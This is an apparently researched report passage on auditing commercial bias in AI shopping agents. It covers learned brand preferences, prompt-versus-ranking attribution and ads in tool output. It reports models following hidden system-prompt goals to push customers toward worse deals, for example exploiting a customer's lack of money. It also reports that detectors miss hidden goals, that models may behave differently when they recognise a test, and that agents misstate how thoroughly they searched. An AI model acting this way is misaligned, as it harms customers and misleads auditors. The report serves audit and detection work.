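| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

The results are strong evidence of partiality for the first four companies. Finke and Casper registered their hypotheses and method before running the main test, and accounting for each model's training cutoff barely changed the results. The effects are too small to recognise in a single conversation, which is a good reason to compare many answers across companies.

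Google's models showed no sign of partiality, although the older Gemini 1.5 Flash had tended to favour Google's services in code. The two studies tested different models and different behaviour, so their results don't conflict. An auditor who finds that a model discusses its maker fairly still has to test what it buys.

Among the four companies with a clear effect, the newest and most capable model was the least partial. This could be real progress, chance, or newer models recognising tests more often and behaving differently. Two Claude models suggested in at least 23 answers that the user might be testing them, for instance with a fabricated story about Anthropic. The set included at most 15 stories about DeepSeek and 12 about Alibaba, so the estimates for those companies may depend heavily on which stories the researchers found.

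The experiment doesn't show what caused the models' partiality. Finke and Casper suggest that a company might have intended it, caused it by accident through training data or instructions, or produced a model that developed a goal of protecting its maker. As possible evidence of intent, they cite Anthropic's published principles for Claude, which tell it to be cautious about causing reputational harm to Anthropic. This evidence is weak because the passage concerns harm from Claude's own actions, and the same document says that Claude shouldn't privilege Anthropic's interests when deciding how to help users.

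The same design would work for product advice. An auditor could write one complaint about leaking batteries, attach it to a retailer's own pack in half of the runs and to an unaffiliated pack in the other half, and give both versions to agents from several companies, including the retailer. If only the retailer's agent treats the complaint as less serious when it concerns the retailer's batteries, the seller's general reputation probably doesn't explain the difference.

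## Brand preferences learned in training

An agent can favour a brand even if no instruction mentions it and no search system has moved it up the list. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) gave three language models lists of ten products with the same price, rating, number of reviews and description. One brand on each list was real and nine were invented. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials with skincare products, and in every trial of a smaller test with AA batteries, where the real brand was Duracell.

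No seller had paid for these recommendations. But if Duracell paid the operator a commission, the agent's purchases might look the same whether the commission or the training caused them.

### Training text, example answers and ratings

Developers train a language model in stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. In doing so, it learns which brands people mention with which products, and in what tone.

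AI search engines seem to favor well-known brands. *The Popular Get More Popular* (Monaco, Lenti and Pierri, 2026) tested three of them with 80 questions in Italian about insurance, travel, fashion, beauty and sport. With web search off, the engines had to rely on what they had learned in training. A brand that people looked up ten times as often as another on Google appeared in 0.87 more answers per 100. With web search on, the figure was 0.89, so searching the web didn't weaken the preference. The evidence linking this preference to training text is indirect, because the researchers measured popularity by Google searches, not by how often each brand appeared in the text.

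How often a brand appears in pretraining text also can't fully explain models' preferences. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) searched ten collections of pretraining text for documents containing both the name of a news outlet and the phrase "journalistic standards". The models ranked Fox News low and CNN and the BBC high, even though Fox News appeared in more of these documents. Such counts can't distinguish praise from criticism, so what the documents say about an outlet may matter more than how many there are.

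A pretrained model continues text instead of answering questions, so developers next train it on example requests paired with good answers. This step is called *supervised fine-tuning*. If the example answers recommend one brand more often than others, the model may learn to do the same.

The developer then trains the model on ratings, in which a person or another model picks the better of two answers to the same request. This training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the preferred one. A common method is *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains the model directly on such pairs.

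Human ratings are expensive, so developers often use a language model as the judge. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reprints an influential prompt for such judges. The prompt tells the judge not to favour particular assistants' names but doesn't mention the brands an answer recommends.

Judges can also have unintended biases. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that, across several kinds of bias, a model's preference conflicted with that of most human raters in 39.4% of comparisons. It traces these biases to the judges' training data. The paper didn't test brands, but a bias toward certain brands could plausibly enter the ratings the same way.

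### The stage at which recommendations change

The most direct evidence on where brand preferences arise comes from *How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026). Parikh first asked 102 models about 42 kinds of product and service. For one question, the model had to name a brand of a product such as running shoes. For another, it had to give a recommendation and then name the one brand it would pick.

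In 26 of the 42 categories, the most common pick differed from the most commonly named brand. Models named Nike but picked Brooks, and named Chrome but picked Firefox. When a model picked a brand, only 31% of its picks matched the brand it usually named. An auditor who asks a model to name a battery brand may therefore learn little about which one it would buy.

To find out when this difference arises, Parikh compared copies of three open models, saved after each stage of training. Each copy received the same list of three brands and the question of which one it would pick. For browsers, the measure was:

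share = P(Firefox) / [P(Firefox) + P(Chrome)]

P is the probability that the model answers with a given brand. A share of 50% means the model is equally likely to pick either brand. Parikh averaged the shares over both list orders and over the 26 categories in which the common pick differed from the commonly named brand.

| Model | After pretraining | After example answers | Change after DPO (90% interval) |
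|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 58% | 52% | +24 points (16 to 33) |
| Tulu 3 8B | 54% | 58% | +11 points (6 to 16) |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 63% | 57% | +16 points (7 to 25) |

Pretraining had already linked some brands with advice. The pretrained Tulu model continued "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20 samples, and "A well-known web browser is" with Chrome in 10. Training on example answers made little difference to how often the model picked each brand from a list. Direct preference optimization (DPO) changed these shares a lot, and a final stage of reinforcement learning left them about the same.

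The rating data contain almost no brand recommendations. Parikh searched for recommendations in the 26 categories among 260,000 pairs of answers used to train the OLMo models. The better answer recommended the commonly picked brand three times, and the worse answer did so once. DPO also changed choices that had nothing to do with brands. Asked to choose a sauce, OLMo 3 7B gave pesto a probability of 5% after pretraining, 27% after the example answers and 67% after DPO.

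Parikh suspects that the models learn brand preferences from the judges that rate their training answers, which is plausible but not established. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the answers for Tulu, and DPO moved Tulu's choices towards GPT-4o's by 8 points (90% interval 2 to 14). However, Parikh had to test a newer version of GPT-4o than the one that rated the answers. A similar test found no clear effect for the two OLMo models, whose data had no single judge.

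The timing is also less certain for OLMo 3 7B. When Parikh had the models write out their picks from their own lists of recommendations, DPO raised this model's share only from 34% to 36%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 42%. The other two models' shares rose by 11 and 15 points with DPO. What a model writes matters more for purchases than its underlying probabilities, so the evidence that the preference forms during DPO is strongest for those two. All three models come from one developer, the Allen Institute for AI, and companies that keep their training private may use different methods.

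### Real brands against invented ones

Monaco and colleagues ran a second experiment to separate the effect of a brand's name from that of its page's content. With web search off, they gave four models a shopping question and the text of five product pages, and asked for a ranking. They kept four pages the same and changed the names on the fifth, sometimes also rewriting its text without altering the facts. They used 24 questions, varied the order of the pages and collected 38,400 rankings.

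The invented brands had no website and shared no distinctive part of their names with real brands. The researchers also invented the product's name and kept the rest of the page word for word the same.

The page had an average rank of 3.21 under its true brand and 3.65 under an invented one, a difference of 0.44 places (95% interval 0.23 to 0.69). Replacing only the product's name moved the page down 0.14 places, and replacing the brand as well moved it down another 0.30. Rewriting the page to make it clearer or more authoritative moved it up only about 0.02 places.

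Much of the advantage came from a brand's familiarity to the model rather than its popularity. A page ranked 0.19 places higher with a less popular real brand than with an invented one, even though the page described another company's product. A more popular brand did not do significantly better than a less popular one. Popularity may therefore matter more when a model has to recall brands than when it is given the pages. These findings also fit Parikh's results, because Brooks and Firefox are familiar brands, though less obvious choices than Nike and Chrome.

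The experiment has two weaknesses. The models could guess the original brand from the text in 38% of attempts even without the names, although the true brand's effect was no larger where they guessed well. An invented brand also differs from a new company, which would have a website and perhaps some customers. Monaco and colleagues suggest testing real brands founded after a model's training ended.

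The preference for a known name is often easy to overcome. In Chu and Hou's battery test, an invented brand beat Duracell in about 67% of trials when it had the smallest rating advantage they tested. For skincare, they estimate that an invented brand would win half the time if its price were 7.3% lower. But the result varies a lot between models, and Claude Sonnet chose the invented skincare brand in only 22% of trials when it had a slightly better rating.

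In the researchers' ranking trials, brand explained 1.2% of the variation, while price, rating and reviews explained 82.4%. These shares depend on how much the researchers varied each feature. Brand matters most when offers are otherwise alike, as packs of batteries often are.

Given these results, auditors testing for planted interests should use brands that are about equally well represented in the model's training data. If the seller with the commercial tie is Duracell and its rival is invented, the agent would favour Duracell even without the tie.

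### Telling a model to ignore a name

Models can also prefer one shop over another when both offer the same product. Khan and colleagues showed 12 models pairs of listings with the same product, price and description, but from different shopping platforms. Best Buy won 97% of its comparisons for electronics and 51% for groceries, a reasonable difference because Best Buy is an electronics retailer. Only two of the models, GPT-4.1 Mini and Microsoft's Phi-4, strongly preferred some platforms over others in this test.

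The researchers also had models choose among news articles on 3,855 events. They tried to remove the preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets by telling the models not to be swayed by preconceived notions about the outlets, but this had little effect and sometimes made the preference stronger. They didn't try the same instruction with shops.

In a separate test with real Amazon offers, instructions did work. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the cheapest seller 70% of the time when told to prioritise price, up from 48.4%, and the fastest 69.3% of the time when told to prioritise speed, up from 53.9%. These sellers differed in price, rating and delivery, and most were not well known, so the test doesn't measure a preference for a seller's name.

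Giving a model a rule for choosing seems easier than making it ignore something, as the ACES tests also suggested. Asking the model to disregard sponsorship worked in the flight tests, but the preference in those tests came from the prompt, not from training.

### How stable the preferences are

A learned preference can persist across many kinds of request. In *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 in March 2025. For each of ten topics, such as laptops and hotels, they asked 207 questions written for nine types of user, including people concerned about price, health or the environment. On average, a model's favourite for a topic appeared among its first five recommendations in 70% to 76% of answers.

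When the researchers repeated the laptop questions five times, the brands came out in almost the same order. The rank correlation was at least 0.95, where 1 means an identical order. But this order combines the answers to 207 questions, so individual answers can still differ a lot. Including a brand among five recommendations also doesn't show that a model would buy it. Samsung appeared in all of DeepSeek's answers about smartphones, but that may just reflect how few large phone makers there are.

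Changing the language of a question can reverse a model's preference. *The Language of the Question Selects the Market* (2026) reports that global suppliers dominated when the question was in English, but the same model named a local supplier in every run when asked in the local language. An auditor should therefore measure preferences in the language customers use.

### Deliberate and accidental preferences

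A company could introduce a preference deliberately at any stage, and each method has an accidental counterpart.

| Stage | Deliberate cause | Accidental cause |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The company adds favourable text about a brand | The web already has more favourable text about it |
| Example answers | The company asks for examples that recommend the brand | The people writing the examples happen to like it |
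| Ratings | The company tells raters to reward answers that recommend it | The judge already prefers it |

The later stages are probably easier to use, because they need far less data than pretraining. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to adopt chosen attitudes to risk. It calculated the probability with which the model should pick each option, then adjusted the model to bring its choices closer to those probabilities. The same approach could presumably target brands. *JU-NLP at Touché* (2025) used ratings to train a model to write promotional text, so commercial uses of this kind of training are also possible.

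Training produces both deliberate and accidental brand preferences by changing the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers. The weights don't record why the developer chose the training data, so the two kinds of preference could lead to the same purchases in every test.

Access to the training data would help but might not settle the question. The OLMo rating data contained almost no recommendations of the brands the models came to pick, so a search for a brand's name could find almost nothing even if the ratings had created the preference. A company might also choose a judge because the judge favours its brand. Many favourable examples wouldn't prove intent either, since people may have written them in good faith. Instructions to raters, contracts with brands and records of what the company tested before release would be better evidence.

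### Whether an unintended preference is commercial bias

A developer could argue that a learned preference isn't commercial bias because nobody intended it. The model favours Duracell because of what people wrote about batteries and how judges rated answers on other subjects. It would favour Duracell whether or not the company paid, so the company's interest doesn't explain the choice.

If those facts are right, so is the conclusion, because the preference would be the same without the commercial tie, not because it was unintended. Models made by companies other than Google often use Google's services in the code they write, which is probably a preference of this kind.

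An agent's preference can result from a commercial tie even if nobody intended it. Suppose a retailer trains its agent on past orders from its website, which has always listed the retailer's own batteries first. The agent learns to prefer those batteries because the retailer owns them, even if the engineers never thought about batteries. Rienecker and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that clicks and other user feedback may reinforce a model's preferences in a similar way.

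The argument is weakest when the developer knows about the preference and profits from it. Suppose the developer earns a commission on brand X, and a test before release shows that the model buys brand X for 60% of vague battery requests, while shoppers comparing the same packs choose it 40% of the time. Engineers offer to correct the preference, but managers refuse because the company would lose income. The preference began as an accident, but without the commission the company would have corrected it and some customers would have received different batteries. The default is therefore commercially biased from the time the managers refuse.

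A company's failure to remove a brand preference is weak evidence of a commercial motive, because the company might have left the preference alone even without one. Correcting it might make the model worse at other tasks, or might not work. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, extra training to correct the judges reduced their average error by only 6.9%.

An auditor with access to the company's records could compare how often the company corrects profitable and unprofitable preferences. Suppose the company knew of 20 unjustified preferences for brands that paid it and 20 for brands that didn't, and it corrected 4 of the first group (20%) and 15 of the second (75%). The difference is 55 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 29 to 81. The auditor would still have to check that the two groups were equally serious and equally hard to fix. An outsider could attempt a rougher version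 by measuring whether preferences for paying brands shrink more slowly from one model release to the next.

The other standards are less forgiving when a bias is unknown or unintended. Under Haupt's condition, affiliation must not predict how the agent treats an offer once its value is known, whatever the reason. If the only brand that pays the company is one the model overrates, the company fails the condition even before anyone notices. Under Lange's fiduciary standard, the developer resembles a trustee who takes over a fund already invested in a business she profits from. She has to deal with the conflict of interest even though she didn't make the investment.

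A developer that doesn't test for brand preferences has a weaker excuse for them than one that tested and missed them. Monaco and colleagues describe swapping brand names as a cheap test that developers could run before release. According to Rienecker and colleagues, a 2024 standard from the engineering association IEEE requires designers to search for unintended biases, including those that would otherwise stay hidden.

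In Parikh's results, Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their answers when asked to recommend an AI assistant, while other companies' models named it in 15%. This preference could be accidental, since developers train models to know their own names. The labs' models also didn't favour their companies' other products, and Google's models recommended Google Search and Chrome less often than other labs' models did. Anthropic earns money when people choose Claude, but the results don't show whether the company knew of the preference before release or tried to correct it.

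## Telling instructions and product rankings apart from the model

A preference learned in training is only one possible source of a default. Suppose a retailer's shopping agent buys the retailer's own AA batteries in 70% of test purchases. The system prompt may tell it to favour them, the retrieval ranking may put them first, or the model may have learned to favour them in training. All three can affect every purchase, so an auditor who sees only the orders can't tell which one mattered. To find out, the auditor has to change one while keeping the others the same.

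### What each test changes

| Test | What changes | What stays the same | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a saved product list to the same model through its API, without the operator's prompt | System prompt | Model and products | The API may serve a different version |
| Turn search off | Ranking and all current product data | Model and prompt | The model can only recall brands |
| Shuffle the saved list | Order of the products | Model, prompt and products | Products that search left out are still missing |
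| Give the same list to a different model | Model | Products and their order | No model is neutral |

The API test works only if the auditor knows which model the retailer uses. The test may also differ from the live product in more than the missing prompt, because the retailer may add the customer's purchase history, apply filters or use a lower reasoning effort.

Turning search off removes prices, stock information and product pages along with the ranking, so the model can name a brand but can't choose an offer. If the preference stays the same without search, as it did for popular brands in the test by Monaco and colleagues, that doesn't rule out bias in the ranking, because the model and the search system can each favour the same brand.

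Shuffling the list tests the effect of its order, but not the effect of how the search system selected the products. If that system dropped every cheap independent pack, the agent can't choose one from the list, whatever the order. The auditor can find the missing packs through an ordinary search and add them to a second version of the list, though outsiders can usually do this only in a copy of the agent.

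Swapping the model helps most when the results are lopsided. If every company's model picks the retailer's pack from the same list, the explanation is probably the list or the pack itself. But a swap can also change the effect of the system prompt, since the new model may respond to it differently.

### How well the API stands in for the product

A chatbot's website and its API cite mostly different sites, and they can also favour different kinds of source. In Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues' audit of product recommendations, ChatGPT's website relied mostly on editorial and review sites, while its API relied more on manufacturers and brands. That could matter for a bias test, because a manufacturer's page is likely to praise its own products.

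An auditor can't correct for this gap with a standard adjustment, because its direction differs between ChatGPT and Gemini. The share of ChatGPT's answers that used only one type of source rose from 39.5% on the website to 52.3% through the API, while Gemini's share fell from 32.5% to 4.2%. The researchers caution that the model's configuration also differed between the website and the API, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the API alone.

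The problem also arises outside shopping. The Decoder describes a German study of more than 24,000 answers to questions about news, in which ChatGPT's API relied more on non-journalistic sources than its website did. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) cites evidence that personalisation can also make real users' sessions differ from plain API calls.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out that developers also make many unannounced updates, so an auditor should run the API test and the test purchases on the same days.

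### Why the shares of blame are not unique

Suppose the auditor gets full access and can replace the operator's prompt and ranking with neutral ones. These invented figures show how often the agent then chooses the owned seller:

| | Neutral ranking | Operator's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | 20% | 35% |
| Operator's prompt | 30% | 70% |

The prompt and the ranking together raise the owned seller's share by 50 percentage points. If the auditor removes the prompt first, the share falls from 70% to 35%, so the prompt seems to account for 35 points. If the auditor removes the ranking first, the share falls from 70% to 30%, and removing the prompt then lowers it by only 10 more points. Both calculations are correct because the prompt's effect depends on whether the ranking is still in place.

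They differ because the two parts reinforce each other. The prompt might tell the agent to prefer the retailer's brand if it is among the first three results, for example, and the ranking might put it there. Each does little without the other. The size of this *interaction* is:

70 − 30 − 35 + 20 = 25 points

The staff who wrote the prompt could truthfully say that it adds only 10 points to a neutral system, and the staff who built the ranking could say that theirs adds only 15. Together, these figures explain only half of the 50-point increase. A critic could instead measure how many points removing either one from the current system would eliminate. That gives 35 for the prompt and 40 for the ranking, which add up to 75, more than the whole increase.

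One compromise is to average over the possible orders. The prompt's share is then (10 + 35)/2 = 22.5 points and the ranking's is (15 + 40)/2 = 27.5, which add up to 50. This average is the *Shapley value*, from the mathematical theory of cooperative games. For any number of parts n, the share of part i is:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of parts that doesn't include i. |S| is the number of parts in S, and v(S) is the owned seller's share when only those parts are the operator's versions. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the parts in S come before i.

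According to *Compositional RL* (2026), the Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the total, interchangeable parts get equal shares, a part that never changes anything gets zero, and when problems are combined, each part's share is the sum of its shares in the separate problems. These conditions make it a consistent way to divide a total, but they don't establish who is responsible. The Shapley value splits the 25-point interaction equally between the prompt and the ranking, even if the ranking staff knew about the prompt and moved the brand up to exploit it.

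The averages can also look more precise than the data allow. With 200 independent runs in each cell, the margin of error on each share is about 6 points. The ranking's estimated contribution is 5 points larger than the prompt's, but the margin of error on that difference is about 9 points, so the auditor couldn't say which contributed more.

A part can have a negative share. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) ran an agent with all 32 combinations of five components and calculated each component's Shapley value. On one set of questions, the value was +0.177 for tool use and −0.029 for planning, so planning made the agent worse on average. The values were different on a set of maths problems. In a shopping agent, a prompt line about getting the lowest price might reduce the bias, and its share might differ between batteries and coffee.

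The shares also depend on what counts as neutral. A random order and an order by price are both defensible, but they could give the ranking very different shares if the retailer's batteries are cheap. A neutral model is even harder to define. The 50 points don't include the model's own preference, which is part of the 20% baseline. With five equally good sellers, chance would produce 20%, but with ten it would produce only 10%. The auditor can replace the model with a rival's, but the rival's model has its own preferences.

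An auditor should publish all four percentages and treat the average as a summary. An operator deciding what to fix needs to know the effect of each removal, which the average doesn't show.

### Detecting a hidden instruction

An outsider usually can't remove the operator's prompt, but its effects may be visible in what the agent writes. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a detector could recognise those effects from the conversation alone.

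Researchers wrote 540 everyday choices between two options, covering 12 areas such as travel and insurance. They asked each of 15 models for a recommendation 20 times per choice, and kept the choices where that model recommended one option clearly more often. In the system prompt, they then instructed the model to get the customer to take the other option, so that a change in its recommendation would come from the prompt.

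In one case, an airline customer who was short of money had to choose between a $150 voucher and a $420 refund. When the model was given no goal, it recommended the refund every time. When told to promote the voucher, it used the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

The full data set has 619,600 replies. The nine open models pushed the operator's option in 13.9% of replies without a goal and 54.1% with one. Google's Gemini models followed an openly stated goal in 86.5% to 91.4% of replies, but GPT-6.1-sol's rate stayed at or below 2.1% under every version of the instruction. The effect of a prompt therefore depends heavily on the model, which is another reason why it is hard to divide the blame between the two.

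The paper's main accuracy figure is 79%. This is how often the best type of detector, seeing only the reply, could distinguish a sales push that exploited something the customer had disclosed, such as distress or lack of money, from ordinary sales talk. Accuracy rose to 83% when the detector also saw the customer's message. Language models that judged the replies without special training averaged at most 62%.

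A model can exploit a customer without being instructed to, so these figures don't show whether an operator's goal was behind the push. Jiang and colleagues tested separately whether detectors could tell. Accuracy was about 83% for the open models and 76% to 77% for closed models that the detectors hadn't seen in training. The table breaks the result down by type of instruction. Each score is the chance that the detector rates a random push with an operator's goal behind it higher than a random push without one, so guessing would score 50%.

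| How the prompt presents the goal | Open models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Openly | 94.9% | 93.7% |
| As company policy | 95.9% | 93.5% |
| With points for success | 98.4% | 94.8% |
| With an order to hide it | 61.2% | 53.3% |

The detectors were good at recognising instructions that the operator hadn't tried to hide, but their accuracy was close to chance when it had. Two human annotators also struggled, correctly judging 56% and 66% of 50 replies from the test with hidden goals.

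The researchers had trained these detectors only on openly stated goals. Training on a mix that included hidden goals raised the score for closed models from 53.3% to 84.3%. But when the mix had no hidden goals, the score for open models stayed at 59.5%, so an auditor may need to anticipate how an operator will hide its goal.

A detector that is fairly accurate on test sets with equal numbers of both kinds of reply can still produce mostly false alarms on real websites if few pushes there come from an operator's goal. Suppose only 10% do, and the detector correctly classifies 76% of each kind. Only about 26% of the pushes it flags would then come from an operator's goal (0.076/0.292). A flag therefore justifies requesting the system prompt but doesn't prove that an instruction exists.

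The study covers advice in a single reply, and an agent that buys batteries without comment may write too little to analyse. The study also tested only goals that opposed the model's own preference. If a model already prefers Duracell and the prompt tells it to favour Duracell, its replies may look the same with and without the instruction.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms could require operators to register their commercial goals for auditors to look up. This would make attribution much easier when operators are honest, but auditors would still need to check for unregistered goals.

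### What brand recommendations reveal about their source

Some companies measure which brands AI systems recommend and present the results as a profile of each system. Žatuchin (2026), in *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations*, tested whether such profiles reflect the system or only the questions asked. The data were 6,324 usable answers that five systems gave to questions about gifts, companies' reputations and business categories such as financial technology.

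A classifier could identify the system from the first 800 characters of a single answer with 97.84% accuracy on the main set of 5,028 answers. Brand names made almost no difference, since accuracy was still 97.72% after Žatuchin masked them and other capitalised words. Formatting statistics alone, such as the use of lists and bold text, gave 95.79% accuracy.

The brand profiles didn't carry over from one subject to another. Žatuchin trained a classifier on profiles from either gifts or business categories and tested it on the other subject. It correctly identified the model as GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash in only 4 of 32 cases, where guessing would get about 16. Gemini named far more brands than GPT-5.2 in answers about gifts (8.41 against 0.94) but fewer in answers about business categories (3.01 against 3.91). An auditor who had seen only the gift answers might have wrongly concluded that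 Gemini generally names more brands.

The *harness*, meaning the software and settings that collect the answers, can also affect the results. A length limit cut off 83.1% of Gemini's answers about business categories. In the one test with a different harness, the classifier recognised all 120 of Perplexity's answers and none of Grok's 120, though Grok's version may also have changed.

Žatuchin founded a company that sells measurements of brand visibility, so the finding limits what that company can claim. Žatuchin proposes separating the effects of the system and the harness by asking every system the same questions through two harnesses. The test would cover at least five subjects in two periods three months apart, record version numbers and include one model whose weights don't change. A shopping audit could use the same plan, with product categories as the subjects, but it would still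 need to vary the prompt and ranking to explain why a system favours a brand.

### How rankings affect agents and people

A ranking can affect which products an agent inspects and which of those it buys. Wadi and Ma found that rank affected agents less than it affected human shoppers. They suggest that a product's displayed features may matter more than its position when an agent searches.

An auditor with the agent's browsing record can check whether it opened the cheaper independent pack. If it didn't, the ranking is a likely cause. If it opened the pack and rejected it, the model or the prompt becomes a more likely cause, but the ranking could still be responsible, since the sponsored slot tested by Li and colleagues changed what agents bought as well as what they inspected.

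The agent's own account of its search doesn't help much. Li and colleagues reviewed 200 shopping runs and found that agents often stated they had searched enough, whether or not they went on to buy the best product.

Results from people aren't a reliable guide to how a model will respond to order. Wadi and Ma found that only agents neglected the middle of a list when inspecting items. People can still neglect the middle when choosing. Ert and Fleischer, in *Mere Position Effect in Booking Hotels Online*, found that people were more likely to choose hotels at the top and bottom of a list.

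The effect of order on a model's choice also depends on the options. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) reports that models tended to favour the first of three options when all were good and later ones when all were weaker. Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths, in *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans*, found that the timing of the question can affect people and models differently. Tests by Besbes and colleagues showed that position effects also differ between models. An auditor should therefore measure these effects with the deployed model, products of similar quality and the operator's format.

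The auditor should also test reasoning effort as a separate possible cause, since position affects agents' choices mainly when effort is low.

### Advertising through tools

Commercial influence can also enter through a tool that another company runs. Many agents call outside tools through the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to services such as product search. The model then reads the tool's output, which can include advertisements.

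In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) looked for such advertisements on 101,363 open MCP servers. They found evidence of advertising on 579 (0.57%), and 226 of those returned ads in response to test queries. Among 122,656 tool packages that run on a user's own computer, only 52 contained ads. These are minimum figures, because many servers require a login and the researchers tested only a limited set of queries. The count also weights unused and busy servers equally, so it doesn't show how often agents encounter ads.

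On about half of the 226 servers, the company that ran the server had inserted the ads. Pouryousef and colleagues couldn't identify who had inserted 41.7% of the ads. Most of those inserted by the server's company were *affiliate links*, which earn it a commission if someone buys. An affiliate link shows that the company has a commercial interest, but not that the ranking favoured the product, which may have been in the results anyway. Sponsored items that the company adds to the results are more direct evidence, but the researchers found only 197 of these, on nine servers.

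A model often can't identify an ad in its input. Only 9.3% of the ads were explicitly labeled as sponsored, and 64.9% of the links hid their destination. A widely used web ad-blocking list matched 4.5% of the links. The researchers propose that MCP results should state who placed each ad, why it was selected and where its link leads. The user's app could then show this information even if the model left it out.

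Ads returned by tools can also distort a comparison of two requests. Repeating a query returned nearly the same ads, with an average Jaccard similarity of 0.938. Changing only the intent, for example by adding "buy" and "online" to a bare product name, reduced the overlap by 0.40. The auditor should therefore save the tool's results as well as the product list, and give the agent the same saved data under both wordings.

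Like a shop's promoted products, ads from a tool create a commercial tie only if the company behind the agent also earns money from them.

### What each level of access can settle

| Access | What the auditor can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Outside tests | Whether the product favours the owned seller | Which part is responsible |
| Logs of searches, product lists and tool results | Whether the agent saw a better offer, and where | Why the ranking put it there or the agent rejected it |
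| System prompt | Whether the operator told the agent to favour a seller | Whether the instruction changed any purchases |
| Model weights | How that version chooses with any prompt and product list | What the live search returns, and why the model has its preferences |

Reading the prompt can show what an operator intended, but not whether it affected the agent's choices. In Jiang and colleagues' test, GPT-6.1-sol mostly didn't follow the goals it was given, while the Gemini models usually did. A neutral prompt doesn't rule out bias introduced by the operator, since the preference could be in a search filter. Operators can change their prompts at any time and use different ones for different customers, so the logs should record which version applied to each purchase.

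The weights are most useful for repeating a test on a model that can't change. A company that won't release its weights could keep a frozen copy and run the auditor's tests on it.

With the logs, the prompt and a frozen model, the auditor can replay real requests. For example, the auditor could rerun the agent on 500 past battery purchases under each combination of prompt (the operator's or a neutral one) and ranking (the operator's or a neutral one). The results would fill in the four cells of the earlier table with real data, so the auditor wouldn't have to rely on a copy of the product.

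### Haupt's protocol

Haupt sets out how a company could use its own records to demonstrate that it doesn't favour itself. For every offer that a user's request brings up, the company records whether it owns the offer and what the user did. It also records the features that it says affect the ranking directly, and saves copies of the ranking rule and the prediction system as they were at the time. The protocol then has three steps:

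1. **Screen the features.** The company measures how strongly each feature is associated with ownership, and publishes a limit. Features above it, perhaps including delivery from the company's own warehouse, can't enter the ranking rule directly. They can only help to predict what users will do.
2. **Estimate how users would respond.** The company shows a small share of users a random ranking and measures how often they click or buy in each position. If it can't do this, it can use events that changed the ranking for reasons unrelated to demand, such as a new eligibility rule.
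3. **Check the declared rule.** The company tests whether the rule it has declared, combined with those estimates, reproduces the rankings that users actually saw.

The company publishes the results as a "Non-Preferencing Card". The third step is especially useful because it checks the company's description of its ranking against the actual rankings. An undeclared boost for the company's own batteries should make the actual rankings differ from the predicted ones.

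However, a company passes under the protocol unless the data show that it favours itself, so one with little data can pass too easily. Suppose a company receives a million requests a day and randomises 0.01% of them, Haupt's example share, which gives 100 randomised requests a day. Reliably distinguishing a 12% click rate from a 10% one takes about 3,800 showings of each kind of offer, or roughly 77 days if every randomised request supplies one useful showing. Testing batteries alone would take far longer. A stricter version would require enough data to rule out any advantage above a set size.

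Haupt's proposed measure of calibration averages the squared difference between the estimated chance of a click and what each user did. This average can be above zero even when the estimate matches the actual click rate. If 10% of users click and the estimate is 10%, the average is 0.09, because each user either clicks or doesn't. An auditor should therefore also group offers with similar estimates and compare each group's predicted and actual click rates.

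Haupt intends the framework to cover AI agents too, but agents complicate each step. A language model reads product descriptions that may name the owner, so the company can't easily keep ownership out of the final choice. The model may not produce an explicit estimate of how satisfied the user will be, so the company would have to build one. An agent also can't buy random batteries for people who haven't agreed to it, although it could randomly choose which of several similar packs to propose for approval.

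The company could run the protocol separately on the search results and on the agent's final choice. If the search results pass but the final choice fails, the cause is probably the prompt, the model or their combination. The company could then rerun the same product lists without the prompt to see how much of the preference remains.
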